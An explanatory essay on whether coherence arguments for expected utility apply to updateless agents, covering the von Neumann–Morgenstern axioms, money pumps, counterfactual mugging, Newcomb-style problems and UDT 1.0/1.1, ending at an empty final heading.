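# What coherence can require of an agent that makes a single decision: updateless decision theory and expected utility

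## Lotteries, utility and arguments from coherence

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning a person or anything else that can choose, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. On the orthodox view, expected utility theory, the agent assigns each possible outcome a number called a utility, averages the utilities of each option's outcomes, weighted by probability, and takes the option with the highest average. The best-known arguments for this view appeal to coherence. They are meant to show that an agent that ranks its options in some other way will have preferences, or make choices, that do not fit together.

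Updateless decision theory raises a difficulty for these arguments. An updateless agent decides, before it observes anything, what it will do in every situation it might meet, and then carries out that plan. On one way of counting, it makes only one choice, so it is unclear what it would mean to call that choice coherent. Coherence might require the choice to fit with the agent's other preferences at the same moment, or with other choices the agent makes or would make. Distinguishing these requirements takes a few definitions and one theorem.

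### A coin and three drinks

Suppose a café owner flips a fair coin for a guest. If it lands heads, the guest may choose tea or coffee. If it lands tails, she may choose tea or cocoa. She cares only about which drink she gets and her money.

An outcome is a description of how things turn out in every respect the agent cares about, such as "coffee, and no money spent". A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, "coffee on heads, tea on tails" gives her each drink with probability ½. A sure cup of tea is a lottery with a single outcome. A mixture is a lottery that uses chance to select between two other lotteries. If the owner flips a second coin, and hands her cocoa on heads and the coffee-or-tea lottery on tails, she gets cocoa with probability ½, and coffee and tea with probability ¼ each. Reducing the mixture to these probabilities assumes that she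 does not mind how many flips it takes. A menu is the set of options available in a choice, so after heads her menu is tea and coffee.

Before the coin lands, the guest's prior is ½ for the world in which it comes up heads and ½ for the world in which it comes up tails. If she sees heads and updates, the probability of the heads world rises to 1 and that of the tails world falls to 0, so what she would have drunk on tails has no weight in her later choices. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every observation she might make. She has four: tea either way; tea on heads and cocoa on tails; coffee on heads and tea on tails; or coffee on heads and cocoa on tails. She can make a single choice among these four policies before the coin lands, or wait for the coin and then choose between two drinks.

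### The four axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions that an agent's preferences between lotteries must meet for expected utility to describe them. Their theorem assumes four axioms. In these axioms X, Y and Z are any lotteries, p is a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and pX + (1 − p)Z is the mixture that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

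- Completeness: the agent prefers X to Y, or prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and it prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, whatever Z may be.

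Completeness is a substantive assumption, because an agent with no preference between two options need not be indifferent between them. EJT's *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the agent may instead have a gap in its preferences, which makes them incomplete. We can tell the two cases apart by slightly improving one option. A guest who is indifferent between tea and coffee will take the tea if the owner adds a biscuit, while a guest who cannot rank the two drinks may still be unable to rank them after the biscuit is added.

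If continuity holds, a small enough chance of even the worst outcome is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people believe death is an exception, and say they would refuse any gamble between dying and gaining $10. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), reply that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

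Independence matters most for what follows. Suppose the guest prefers coffee to tea, and the owner will give her cocoa on tails whatever she does. By independence, she must prefer "coffee on heads, cocoa on tails" to "tea on heads, cocoa on tails". The same holds if the owner replaces the cocoa with a glass of water or a thousand dollars. She gets the same thing on tails under both options, so it must not affect how she ranks them. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* compares this axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, because the other three axioms are relatively uncontroversial and most of the theory's structure depends on this one.

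The theorem itself is an "if and only if". Take a finite set of outcomes, and a set of lotteries over them that includes every mixture of its own members. An agent's preferences between those lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

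where lottery L yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, and so on.

### Reading utility off lotteries

The utilities come from the agent's own preferences. If the guest prefers cocoa to coffee and coffee to tea, we can assign tea a utility of 0 and cocoa a utility of 1. We then offer her a choice between a sure coffee and a lottery that yields cocoa with probability q and tea otherwise, and raise q until she is indifferent. If that happens at q = ¾, the utility of coffee is ¾. Steele and Stefánsson use the same method with holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and trace it to Frank Ramsey in 1926.

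The next lottery is "coffee on heads, tea on tails". The guest is indifferent between coffee and a ¾ chance of cocoa, so we can replace the coffee with that chance. By independence (in a version for indifference, which follows from the four axioms together), she is indifferent between the original lottery and the new one. The new one gives her cocoa with probability ½ × ¾ = ⅜ and tea with probability ⅝. Every lottery over the three drinks reduces in this way to some chance of cocoa with tea as the alternative, and between two such lotteries she prefers the one with the larger chance of cocoa. For the coffee-or-tea lottery that chance is ⅜, which is also its expected utility, ½ × ¾ + ½ × 0. The averaging therefore follows from independence and the way her indifference fixes the utilities, without a further assumption about how an agent ought to treat them.

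The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, so utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for tea, coffee and cocoa describe this guest equally well. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change the preferences they describe.

The guest need not be averaging how much she enjoys each drink. *On The Independence Axiom* distinguishes two things called "utility". One is a score that records only the order in which someone ranks sure things. Scores of 0, 2 and 3 for tea, coffee and cocoa record the guest's order, and so do 0, 2 and 10. Averages of these scores can't tell us which gamble she prefers, because they depend on which set we use. A coin flip between tea and cocoa averages 1.5 on the first set, which is less than the 2 for a sure coffee, but 5 on the second, which is more. The other is von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which exists only because the agent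 already has preferences between lotteries that satisfy the axioms. The guest's ¾ could mean that she enjoys coffee nearly as much as cocoa or that she dislikes gambling for her drinks, and we can't tell which from the number. So nobody can defend expected utility by saying that it is only sensible to average how much one values things, because without independence there may be no numbers of the right kind to average.

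The theorem also concerns an agent's preferences at one time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steele and Stefánsson describe the standard theories as theories of a "one shot only" decision. Coherence in this sense applies to the agent's whole ranking, which covers infinitely many lotteries. The agent will never be offered nearly all of these, and a single choice reveals very little of the ranking. If the guest is offered tea or coffee and takes coffee, her choice is consistent with every utility function that puts coffee at least as high as tea. The theorem also leaves open why an agent should satisfy the axioms.

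### How a coherence argument works

Coherence arguments are meant to supply the reason. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the Arbital encyclopedia, gives their general form: an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some particular way, or else the agent suffers some particular penalty. The penalty is usually a dominated result, meaning one that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. A coherence argument for an axiom first shows that an agent whose choices break the axiom can be led, through choices it makes willingly, to a dominated result. It then relies on the premise that a rational agent would not let this happen.

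Writers on AI safety often present the whole argument as a theorem and conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will behave as expected utility maximisers. EJT objects that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies, and the arguments that do deal with them rely on substantive assumptions that might be false. The objection is right about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and it is useful here because it draws attention to the assumptions, one of which concerns how many choices the agent makes.

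The simplest coherence argument is the money pump for cyclic preferences. Suppose a second guest in the café prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee, and tea to cocoa. Her preferences violate transitivity, and she would pay at least a cent to act on each one. She starts with a tea. The owner offers her coffee for the tea and one cent, then cocoa for the coffee and one cent, then tea for the cocoa and one cent. She accepts each offer and ends up with tea again and three cents less. If she had refused every offer, she would have the same tea and the three cents, so her series of trades is dominated.

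Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses the example of a professor who bribes a dean $20 at a time to swap one job contract for another. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the trades are between pizza toppings, and the agent pays the penny only once. These details don't affect the argument. In each version, the agent wants to make every trade, and the loss appears only when one considers the trades together.

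A well-known reply is that the guest should look ahead. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance and knows that they will stop if she refuses one. She can then see that once she holds the cocoa she will pay to get her tea back, so accepting the second offer means ending up with tea and three cents less. She prefers to stop at coffee, so she pays one cent for a drink she likes better than tea, and nobody has exploited her.

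Gustafsson accepts this reply and rearranges the offers to get around it. The owner first offers to go away and leave her with her tea for one cent. If she refuses, he will offer to swap the tea for cocoa, and if she refuses again, for coffee, with both swaps free. She knows all this from the start and reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take the coffee, since she prefers it to tea. The middle offer is therefore in effect a choice between cocoa and coffee, and she would take the cocoa. That makes the first offer a choice between cocoa and tea with one cent less, and she prefers the tea. So she pays the cent, although she could have kept the tea for free by refusing all three offers.

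This second pump is close to the case of a single decision, because the guest makes only one choice before the transaction ends. But her reasoning for paying depends on two further choices that she expects she would make and never reaches. Without those choices, the pump doesn't work. If the owner offers her tea, coffee and cocoa for free and lets her pick once, her preferences still cause some trouble, because for each drink there is another she likes better, and the rule "choose something to which you prefer nothing" permits her no drink at all. But whichever drink she picks, she has paid nothing for it, and no other option is the same drink with more money.

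The money-pump arguments for the other axioms vary in strength. Gustafsson offers money pumps for completeness and independence, but finds only something close to one for continuity. The pump for independence plays a large part in the debate about updateless agents. EJT points out that Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences may escape several of them at once. The pump against cyclic preferences does not assume completeness.

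Gustafsson's argument does not require that café owners actually do this. He relies on the principle that if a combination of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then that combination is irrational in every situation, including those where it does no harm. His reason is that whether an agent is rational should not depend on luck in which situations it faces. Under this principle, a money pump can count against an agent that will never meet one. But the principle applies only if the series of offers is possible, and Gustafsson calls that assumption substantial, since some outcomes may be unable to occur in the order that the pump needs. There is a particular reason to doubt the assumption for an agent that chooses one policy and never chooses again.

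## Choosing a policy and choosing after an observation

For the guest in the café, choosing a policy before the coin lands and choosing a drink afterwards are different calculations. Write O for what an agent observes, A for the action it takes and U for the utility of the outcome. An updateful agent that has observed o takes the action a with the highest value of

E[U | O = o, A = a]

where E stands for expected utility and the vertical bar for "given". An updateless agent looks for the policy π with the highest value of

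E[U | π]

and, when it observes o, takes π(o), the action that this policy assigns to o. It computes E[U | π] from its prior, so the observation has no effect on which policy comes out best. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use this difference to sort decision theories into updateful and updateless ones. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call the updateless procedure "policy selection".

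The guest's utilities were 0 for tea, ¾ for coffee and 1 for cocoa. The policy "coffee on heads, cocoa on tails" therefore has a prior expected utility of ½ × ¾ + ½ × 1 = ⅞, and her other three policies have ½, ⅜ and 0. If she instead waits to see the coin before choosing, she prefers coffee to tea after heads and cocoa to tea after tails, so she gets the same drinks as under the best policy.

An updateless agent can still act on what it sees. The guest's best policy gives her different drinks on heads and on tails, so she has to look at the coin to carry it out, but she doesn't rank her policies again after looking. A resolute agent also sticks to an earlier plan, but it may update its beliefs along the way.

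Neither formula specifies how to work out what follows from an action or a policy. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish three approaches. Evidential theories treat the choice as evidence about the rest of the world. Causal theories count only what the choice would bring about. Functional theories consider what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave a different output everywhere it runs. Each approach has an updateful and an updateless version, making six theories. Being updateless doesn't determine the right choice in every case. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself observes nothing before it moves, so updating makes no difference. A causal agent betrays its copy either way, because its choice does not cause the copy's. The examples below assume that whatever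 predicts or copies the agent tracks the policy the agent chooses.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced the standard example of a conflict between the two procedures in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a March 2009 essay. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's decisions and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin comes up tails, and Omega asks for the money. Paying has no other effect, and the agent will never meet Omega again.

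Only one action matters here, so there are two policies to compare, "pay on tails" and "refuse on tails". If we let utility equal dollars, their values from the prior are

E[U | pay] = ½ × 10,000 + ½ × (−100) = 4,950

E[U | refuse] = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

and the updateless agent pays. An updateful agent has seen tails, so the heads world now has probability 0 and the $10,000 drops out of the calculation. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing, so it refuses.

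Considering whole policies would not help the updateful agent at this point. Given tails, the policy "pay on tails" is worth −$100 and "refuse on tails" is worth 0, the same comparison as before. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that an agent has to both evaluate policies and stop conditioning on its observations in order to act as it would have committed itself to act.

If the agent had heard of the game in advance, it could have signed a contract to pay a third party $1,000 if it refused Omega. Refusing would then cost more than paying. Nesov rules this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the coin has landed. An updateless agent pays without a contract because it acts on the policy it would have chosen beforehand, even if it had no chance to choose a policy then.

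The value of such a contract to an updateful agent depends on when the agent can sign it. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a causal agent would commit to paying before Omega examined it, because the commitment would then affect what Omega found. After the examination, it would refuse to commit, even before learning how the coin landed. An evidential agent would still commit at that stage, because it takes its own choice as evidence of Omega's prediction, and would refuse only once it learned that the coin had landed tails. According to the entry, however, an agent that thinks it may be the simulation inside Omega's prediction can reach the updateless answer even after updating.

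A common objection in the discussion below Nesov's essay is that some other being might reward the opposite behaviour. One commenter describes "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. Paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33, which makes Omega at least about twice as likely as No-mega. A fully updateless agent still uses this prior when Omega is standing in front of it, because dismissing No-mega at that point would mean updating on Omega's appearance.

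The conflict does not require a being like Omega. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob, who is good at working out how she plays. She loses $1 if he is certain the card is high, 25 cents if he thinks high and low equally likely, and nothing if he is certain it is low. Once she sees a low card, showing it costs her nothing and hiding it costs her 25 cents, so an updateful Alice shows it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, an average of 50 cents per game. If she never shows a card, she loses 25 cents each time. An updateless Alice therefore hides the low card.

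### From separate answers to whole policies

Wei Dai published the first version of updateless decision theory, now called UDT 1.0, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009. He imagines a decision algorithm that receives an input X, containing all of its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. He represents the worlds relevant to its preferences as programs, some of which run the algorithm or something that predicts it. For each possible Y, the algorithm works out how these programs would run if it returned Y on input X, and it returns the Y with the best result. It never sets the probability of a world to zero because that world conflicts with X.

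McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the calculation as a formula:

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

Here E is one complete history of what happens in all the programs, M(X, Y, E) is the probability of that history if the algorithm answers X with Y, and the sum runs over every possible history. In counterfactual mugging, X is "the coin came up tails". The prediction in the heads world depends on how the algorithm answers this input, so that world still affects the choice, and UDT 1.0 pays.

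Dai assumes expected utility in this theory without arguing for it, and he calls its use for uncertainty about mathematics a "temporary placeholder". His general formulation allows a utility function over what happens in all the worlds together. If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, this reduces to the familiar form, with a probability for each world and a utility for what happens within it. Dai leaves open whether an agent's preferences must be independent in this way.

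UDT 1.0 considers one input at a time, and in 2010 Dai found a case where this causes a problem. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each receives $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise. There are four policies.

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
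| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Copy 1 has to work out what the other copy would do if copy 1 answered A. If it concludes that the other would also answer A, then by symmetry the other would answer B if copy 1 answered B, so both options seem to be worth nothing. If it concludes that the other would answer B, then by symmetry the other would answer A if copy 1 answered B, so both options seem to be worth $10. In either case copy 1 is indifferent and may as well pick A. But the other copy reasons in the same way and may also pick A, and then neither gets any money.

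UDT 1.0 can succeed here. If the function M takes as given that copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B, each copy finds that its own answer is best, and both get paid. But M would then already contain the solution, and nothing in UDT 1.0 picks out this pair of answers.

Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, puts the input aside at first and compares whole mappings from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, it finds the mapping f* with the highest value of

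EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

and then returns f*(X). In the example, two mappings tie at $10. Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, say in favour of "A for 1, B for 2", so they give different answers and each receives $10.

The problem can arise without a tie. In a variant in the LessWrong entry, someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent assigns probability q to taking the $10 had the coin landed the other way, and thinks its present choice has no bearing on this. Taking $10 is then worth 10q and taking $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so it takes the $10 whenever q is above ⅔. If it does this whichever way the coin lands, it gets $10 for certain. Each choice is the best one given the other,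 but a different pair would have earned twice as much. UDT 1.1 compares the pairs directly and takes $20 on both sides of the coin.

### When planning and updating agree

Most decisions involve no copies or predictors, and in ordinary cases the two procedures give the same result. To see why, start with an identity that holds for any policy:

E[U | π] = Σ P(o | π) · E[U | o, π]

The sum runs over the possible observations, and P(o | π) is the probability of observing o if the agent follows π. In words, the prior expected utility of a policy is the average of its expected utilities after each observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. Now assume two things:

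- The probability of each observation does not depend on the policy.
- The expected payoff after each observation depends only on the action the policy assigns to that observation.

We can then replace P(o | π) with P(o), and E[U | o, π] with E[U | o, π(o)], which gives

E[U | π] = Σ P(o) · E[U | o, π(o)]

Each observation now has its own term in the sum, and the policy affects that term only through the action it assigns to that observation. Since the agent can choose each action separately, it maximizes the sum by choosing the action with the highest expected utility given each observation. An updateful agent would choose the same actions. In the café, the terms are ½ × ¾ for coffee on heads and ½ × 1 for cocoa on tails, and changing the drink on heads doesn't affect the term for tails.

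In a longer example from Dai's essay, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and an algorithm must state the probability that the next ball is red before each draw. Its score is logarithmic, so stating the true probability gives the best average result. An updateful agent revises its probabilities after each draw. Dai's algorithm instead looks for the mapping from past draws to predictions that has the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. The best mapping gives the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In his sample run the first two balls are red, and the predictions go from 5/10 to 4/9 to 3/8, as they would with updating. Both conditions hold here, because the predictions don't affect which balls come out and the score for each draw depends only on the prediction made for that draw.

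The agreement between choosing a policy and choosing after an observation has limits. If an observation has probability zero, its term drops out of the policy's expected utility, so the prior gives no reason to prefer one action there over another. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) notes the same about positions in a game that a player never reaches. The updateful calculation can also break down there, because it divides by the probability of reaching the position. If the probability is small but positive, the two procedures agree on the action but not on how much it matters. In one of the paper's examples, a player who is already at an unlikely position would gain 1 by switching her move. Before the game starts, the expected gain from the same switch is only the probability of reaching that position.

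The derivation also assumes that the agent remembers where it has been. An agent that passes through the same situation twice without knowing it, like the absent-minded driver in a well-known puzzle, may find it hard to reconcile the best plan with the best choice at each point. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) treats the two as separate solution concepts. The first line of the derivation also takes the value of a policy to be its expected utility, so the derivation can't show that an agent should maximise expected utility, only that an agent which does so will usually get the same answer by planning as by updating.

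### Which condition fails

In counterfactual mugging the coin is fair whatever the agent's policy, so the probability of each observation is fixed. But the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. Paying on tails contributes −$100 to one term of the sum and $10,000 to the other, and the updateful agent counts only the −$100. The card game and the case of the two copies have the same structure. What Alice loses with a high card depends on what she does with a low one. Both copies exist whatever they choose, but the payoff to the copy with number 1 depends on the answer to number 2.

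The other condition fails in a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which MacDermott and colleagues work through. An agent sees two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds either $1 million or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the second. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put the million in the second box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Once the agent sees the million, its payoff depends only on what it does next. It gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one, so an updateful agent takes both. But the probability of seeing the million depends on the policy:

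- Take both boxes whatever they contain: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.
- Take only the second box if it is full, and both if it is empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

An updateless agent therefore leaves the $1,000 when it sees the million. An agent following any of the paper's three updateless theories does this, while an agent following any of its three updateful theories takes both boxes.

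The problem only makes sense if the predictor responds to the agent's policy and not just to its action. Suppose the predictor tried to fill the box exactly when the agent would in fact take one box. If the agent's policy were "take one box if and only if the million is missing", every prediction would be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor predict what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which every policy specifies.

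Soares and Fallenstein give a more hostile example, which they call counterfactual blackmail. A researcher who can predict an artificial agent perfectly has a computer virus that would cost them both at least $150 million. The agent can stop the virus by paying $100 million. The cautious researcher releases it only if the agent would pay. Once the virus is out, paying loses less than refusing, so an updateful agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher does not release it.

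This example complicates what I said above about zero-probability observations.

The action a policy assigns to an observation can matter here even if the observation never occurs. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the demand has probability zero because the agent would refuse. Refusing would be riskier if the researcher were less accurate. If the researcher misjudges the agent with probability e, refusing costs $150 million × e on average and paying costs $100 million × (1 − e), so refusing is better as long as e is below 40%.

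Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* distinguishes updateful from updateless agents by which problems are fair to them. A problem is fair to an updateful agent only if the payoff depends solely on what the agent does given the inputs it actually received. A problem can be fair to an updateless agent even if the payoff also depends on what the agent would have done given other inputs.

Soares and Fallenstein claim that policy selection does better whenever the two procedures differ. They argue that an agent choosing among policies can always pick the one that matches an updateful agent's behaviour, while an updateful agent cannot always imitate policy selection. This is correct if we score agents by prior expected utility, because the updateless agent picks the policy with the highest score, and the updateful agent's policy is among its options. But an agent that pays Omega after seeing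 tails is $100 poorer than one that refuses, so someone who scores agents from that point will disagree.

So the dispute is about the point of view from which to evaluate a choice. *Imperfect-Recall Games* argues that artificial agents and teams should judge their actions by the effect on expected utility as calculated before the game starts. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is more doubtful about comparing a hypothetical choice between plans with the choices an agent actually faces, and suggests that perhaps we should take the hypothetical choice less seriously. His doubt applies to Nesov's example, in which nobody offered the agent a choice before the coin landed.

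### Counting decisions

A UDT 1.1 agent makes one decision, however many observations are possible. As McAllister points out, once the agent has found the best mapping and remembers it, it needs no further expected-utility calculations and only has to look up the action for whatever it observes. If it forgot the mapping, it could repeat the calculation and get the same result, because the calculation does not use the observation. Game theorists do something similar when they write a game in normal form, as a list of complete strategies and their payoffs. MacDermott and colleagues remark that this in effect has each player make a single decision that does not depend on any observation.

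An updateful agent makes one decision for each possible observation. The guest in the café has two decisions, one after heads and one after tails. The coin lands only once, so on any visit she makes one of them, and the other is the decision she would have made if the coin had landed the other way. With ten possible observations and two actions after each, an updateful agent has ten choices between two actions, while a UDT 1.1 agent has one choice among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. A UDT 1.0 agent does not update, but it works out its answer to each input separately, so by this count it also makes one decision per observation.

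An agent that makes only one decision has to choose a policy that assigns an action to everything it might observe. If it observes something its policy doesn't cover, it has to make a second decision. *Embedded Agency* notes that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

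## The argument that a single decision has nothing to be coherent with

In December 2022, Scott Garrabrant (a co-author of *Embedded Agency*) and Vladimir Nesov discussed online whether coherence arguments apply to an updateless agent. Someone had asked why people who worry about AI so often use expected utility maximisers as their model of a dangerous system. Garrabrant and Nesov agreed that it is hard to say what coherence would mean for an agent that chooses one policy, but they drew different conclusions.

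### Garrabrant's claim and Nesov's answer

Garrabrant argued that expected utility maximisation is a theoretical mistake, and he thought the mistake was visible in a passage of Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In that passage, an agent sees how a coin has landed and updates to believe it has a 90% chance of $5 million and a 10% chance of nothing. It then compares its options without considering the worlds in which the coin landed the other way. Garrabrant said that every argument for utility he knew of assumes or implies this kind of updating. But he holds that reflectively stable agents, meaning agents that would not want to change how they make decisions, are updateless and don't update in this way.

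Garrabrant claimed only that a rational agent need not have a utility function, not that it can't have one. Another participant objected that functional decision theory uses expected utility. Garrabrant agreed and said that UDT does too, but he thought that people had kept the formula without checking whether the arguments for it still worked. He did not expect AI systems produced by machine learning to be updateless, at least not by the time humans had lost control of them. He thought that systems that understood themselves and could easily modify themselves might become updateless, and one can argue for this in the same way that people argue that such systems will acquire utility functions.

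Nesov answered that we can ask whether an agent's decisions are coherent only if it could make decisions in several possible situations. An updateless agent picks its policy in one situation, so there is no other decision for this one to fit with. Even if we treat each policy as a lottery over outcomes, the agent still picks one lottery from the complete set, rather than facing many situations that each offer a different small selection.

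Garrabrant accepted this and added that it makes the use of expected utility in UDT look odd. Nesov thought the same point was an argument against updatelessness. He thought every decision theory needs some principle of coherence, though he left open which one, and that pure updatelessness can't include one. He thought expected utility theory is also flawed because it relies on updating where it shouldn't. Since both are incomplete, he said, neither can be used to show that the other is a mistake.

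### The premises

Neither of them set out the argument in numbered steps, but it can be put like this:

1. Coherence is a relation between choices in several situations.
2. An agent that selects a policy faces only one situation.
3. The case for expected utility rests on coherence of this kind.
4. So nothing requires the preferences of such an agent to have the form of expected utility.

The claims about coherence and about the single situation are Nesov's. The conclusion is closer to Garrabrant's view, but his objection is narrower than this argument. The guest with cyclic preferences pays a cent for each trade, and her loss doesn't depend on updating, because no coin lands during the trades and, in the version where she knows all the offers in advance, she learns nothing along the way. Garrabrant said later in the discussion that the argument for independence is the one that depends on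 updating. He would let an updateless agent have any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, including one that puts a mixture of two outcomes above both of them, and pick the policy whose lottery it ranks highest.

That is enough for his purpose, since expected utility fails without independence. If the argument from single decisions works, it also removes the support that coherence between choices was meant to give to completeness and transitivity.

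*The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a follow-up essay to *On The Independence Axiom*, treats how an agent scores gambles as a separate question from how its earlier and later choices relate. Being updateless settles the point of view from which an agent selects its policy, but not whether it scores the resulting gambles by expected utility or in some other way. According to the essay, a scoring rule can't be judged coherent or incoherent by itself, only together with how the agent plans and how it works out what its options lead to. On this view, neither rejecting nor keeping expected utility is automatically incoherent.

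The conclusion also follows only if the case for expected utility rests entirely on coherence between choices. Someone might instead defend independence directly, as a claim about which attitudes to risk are reasonable, and that defence would not depend on how many choices the agent makes.

### What a single menu requires

To choose from one menu, an agent needs at least one option to which it prefers no other. Suppose it prefers policy A to B, B to C, and C to A. If these are the only policies, it has no such option. But if there is also a policy D that it prefers to all three, it can choose D, and the cycle doesn't affect its choice. Likewise, if the café owner added lemonade to the menu and the guest with cyclic preferences liked it best, she could order it despite the cycle.

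The encyclopedia entry *Revealed Preference* describes transitivity as a very restrictive condition for the existence of a best option. The weakest condition it lists is acyclicity, which rules out cycles of strict preference. Acyclicity guarantees an unbeaten option in every finite menu, but an agent that chooses once needs one only in the menu it has.

An agent that makes a single decision needn't have complete preferences either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person chooses among five objects, A to E. If she knows that she prefers A to each of the others, she doesn't have to rank B, C, D and E. An agent may also be unable to rank its best options. In *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, the economist KC Border (2012) imagines being offered a holiday in Cork or in Ayr, which he may be unable to rank. He distinguishes a greatest option,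 which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, to which nothing else is preferred. If he can't rank Cork and Ayr, neither is greatest, but both are maximal, and he can take either.

Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) gives a practical reason to allow this: people may have to choose before they have finished judging their options.

Incomplete preferences can lead an agent to a worse outcome over several choices. Suppose the guest prefers tea with a biscuit to plain tea but can't rank coffee against either. She starts with the tea and biscuit, swaps them for coffee, and then swaps the coffee for plain tea. She had no preference against either swap, but she has lost a biscuit. If she instead chooses a plan for both offers at the start, she can compare the outcomes. She rejects the plan to swap twice because it leaves her with plain tea, which she likes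 less than the tea and biscuit she could have kept. Keeping the tea and biscuit is acceptable, and so is stopping at coffee. She can carry out a plan to stop at coffee without going against a preference, because she has none between coffee and plain tea.

A single choice also can't show whether an agent has gaps in its preferences. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, cite a result of Suzumura's that incomplete preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ordering if and only if no cycle in them includes a strict preference. The guest's preferences meet this condition. We could rank coffee above the tea and biscuit, below the plain tea, or in between. If she chooses once and takes coffee, she makes the same choice as someone who ranked coffee first.

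Independence doesn't constrain a single choice either. Suppose a guest prefers coffee to tea, but of the four café policies she likes "tea on heads, cocoa on tails" best. Independence requires her to prefer "coffee on heads, cocoa on tails". But to see the violation, we have to know both which policy she picks and how she ranks coffee against tea. If she only ever picks a policy, she never has to choose between coffee and tea by themselves. Continuity is a condition on how she ranks many mixtures, so a single choice from a finite menu can't violate it.

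### What one choice reveals

Economists use revealed preference theory to test whether choices fit together. If a person chooses x when she could have chosen y, they infer that she likes x at least as much as y. The weak axiom of revealed preference then forbids her to choose y over x on another occasion when both are available. Breaking this rule takes at least two choices from different menus.

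It isn't always obvious how many choices an agent has made. Border imagines having a burrito in the cafeteria on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday, and asks whether this is three choices from the same menu or one choice of a three-day plan. He considers the question deeply philosophical and doesn't pursue it. But he notes that in some economic models a person makes a single choice of a hugely detailed plan for her entire life, and an observer can infer almost nothing from it. An updateless agent that selects a policy is in the same position as that person.

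A single choice of policy is always compatible with maximising expected utility. If the chosen policy has a utility of 1 and every other policy has a utility of 0, the agent has picked the best one. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* uses a similar construction for an agent's whole policy, in which an action gets a utility of 1 if the policy would take it after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. Every policy maximises a utility function of this sort, even a policy of twitching at random intervals. So if "maximising expected utility" only means acting in a way that is optimal under some utility function, an updateless agent always does it.

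This helps to explain Nesov's reservation. Requiring only that an agent take the policy it likes best rules out no policy, since an agent might like any of them best. A theory meant to distinguish good decisions from bad ones needs a further constraint. We could fix what the agent cares about. If it cared only about money, for instance, a single choice could be wrong because it wastes money. But the choice would be wrong by the standard of the agent's aims, and we would not need a second choice to see that.

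### Taking policies off the menu

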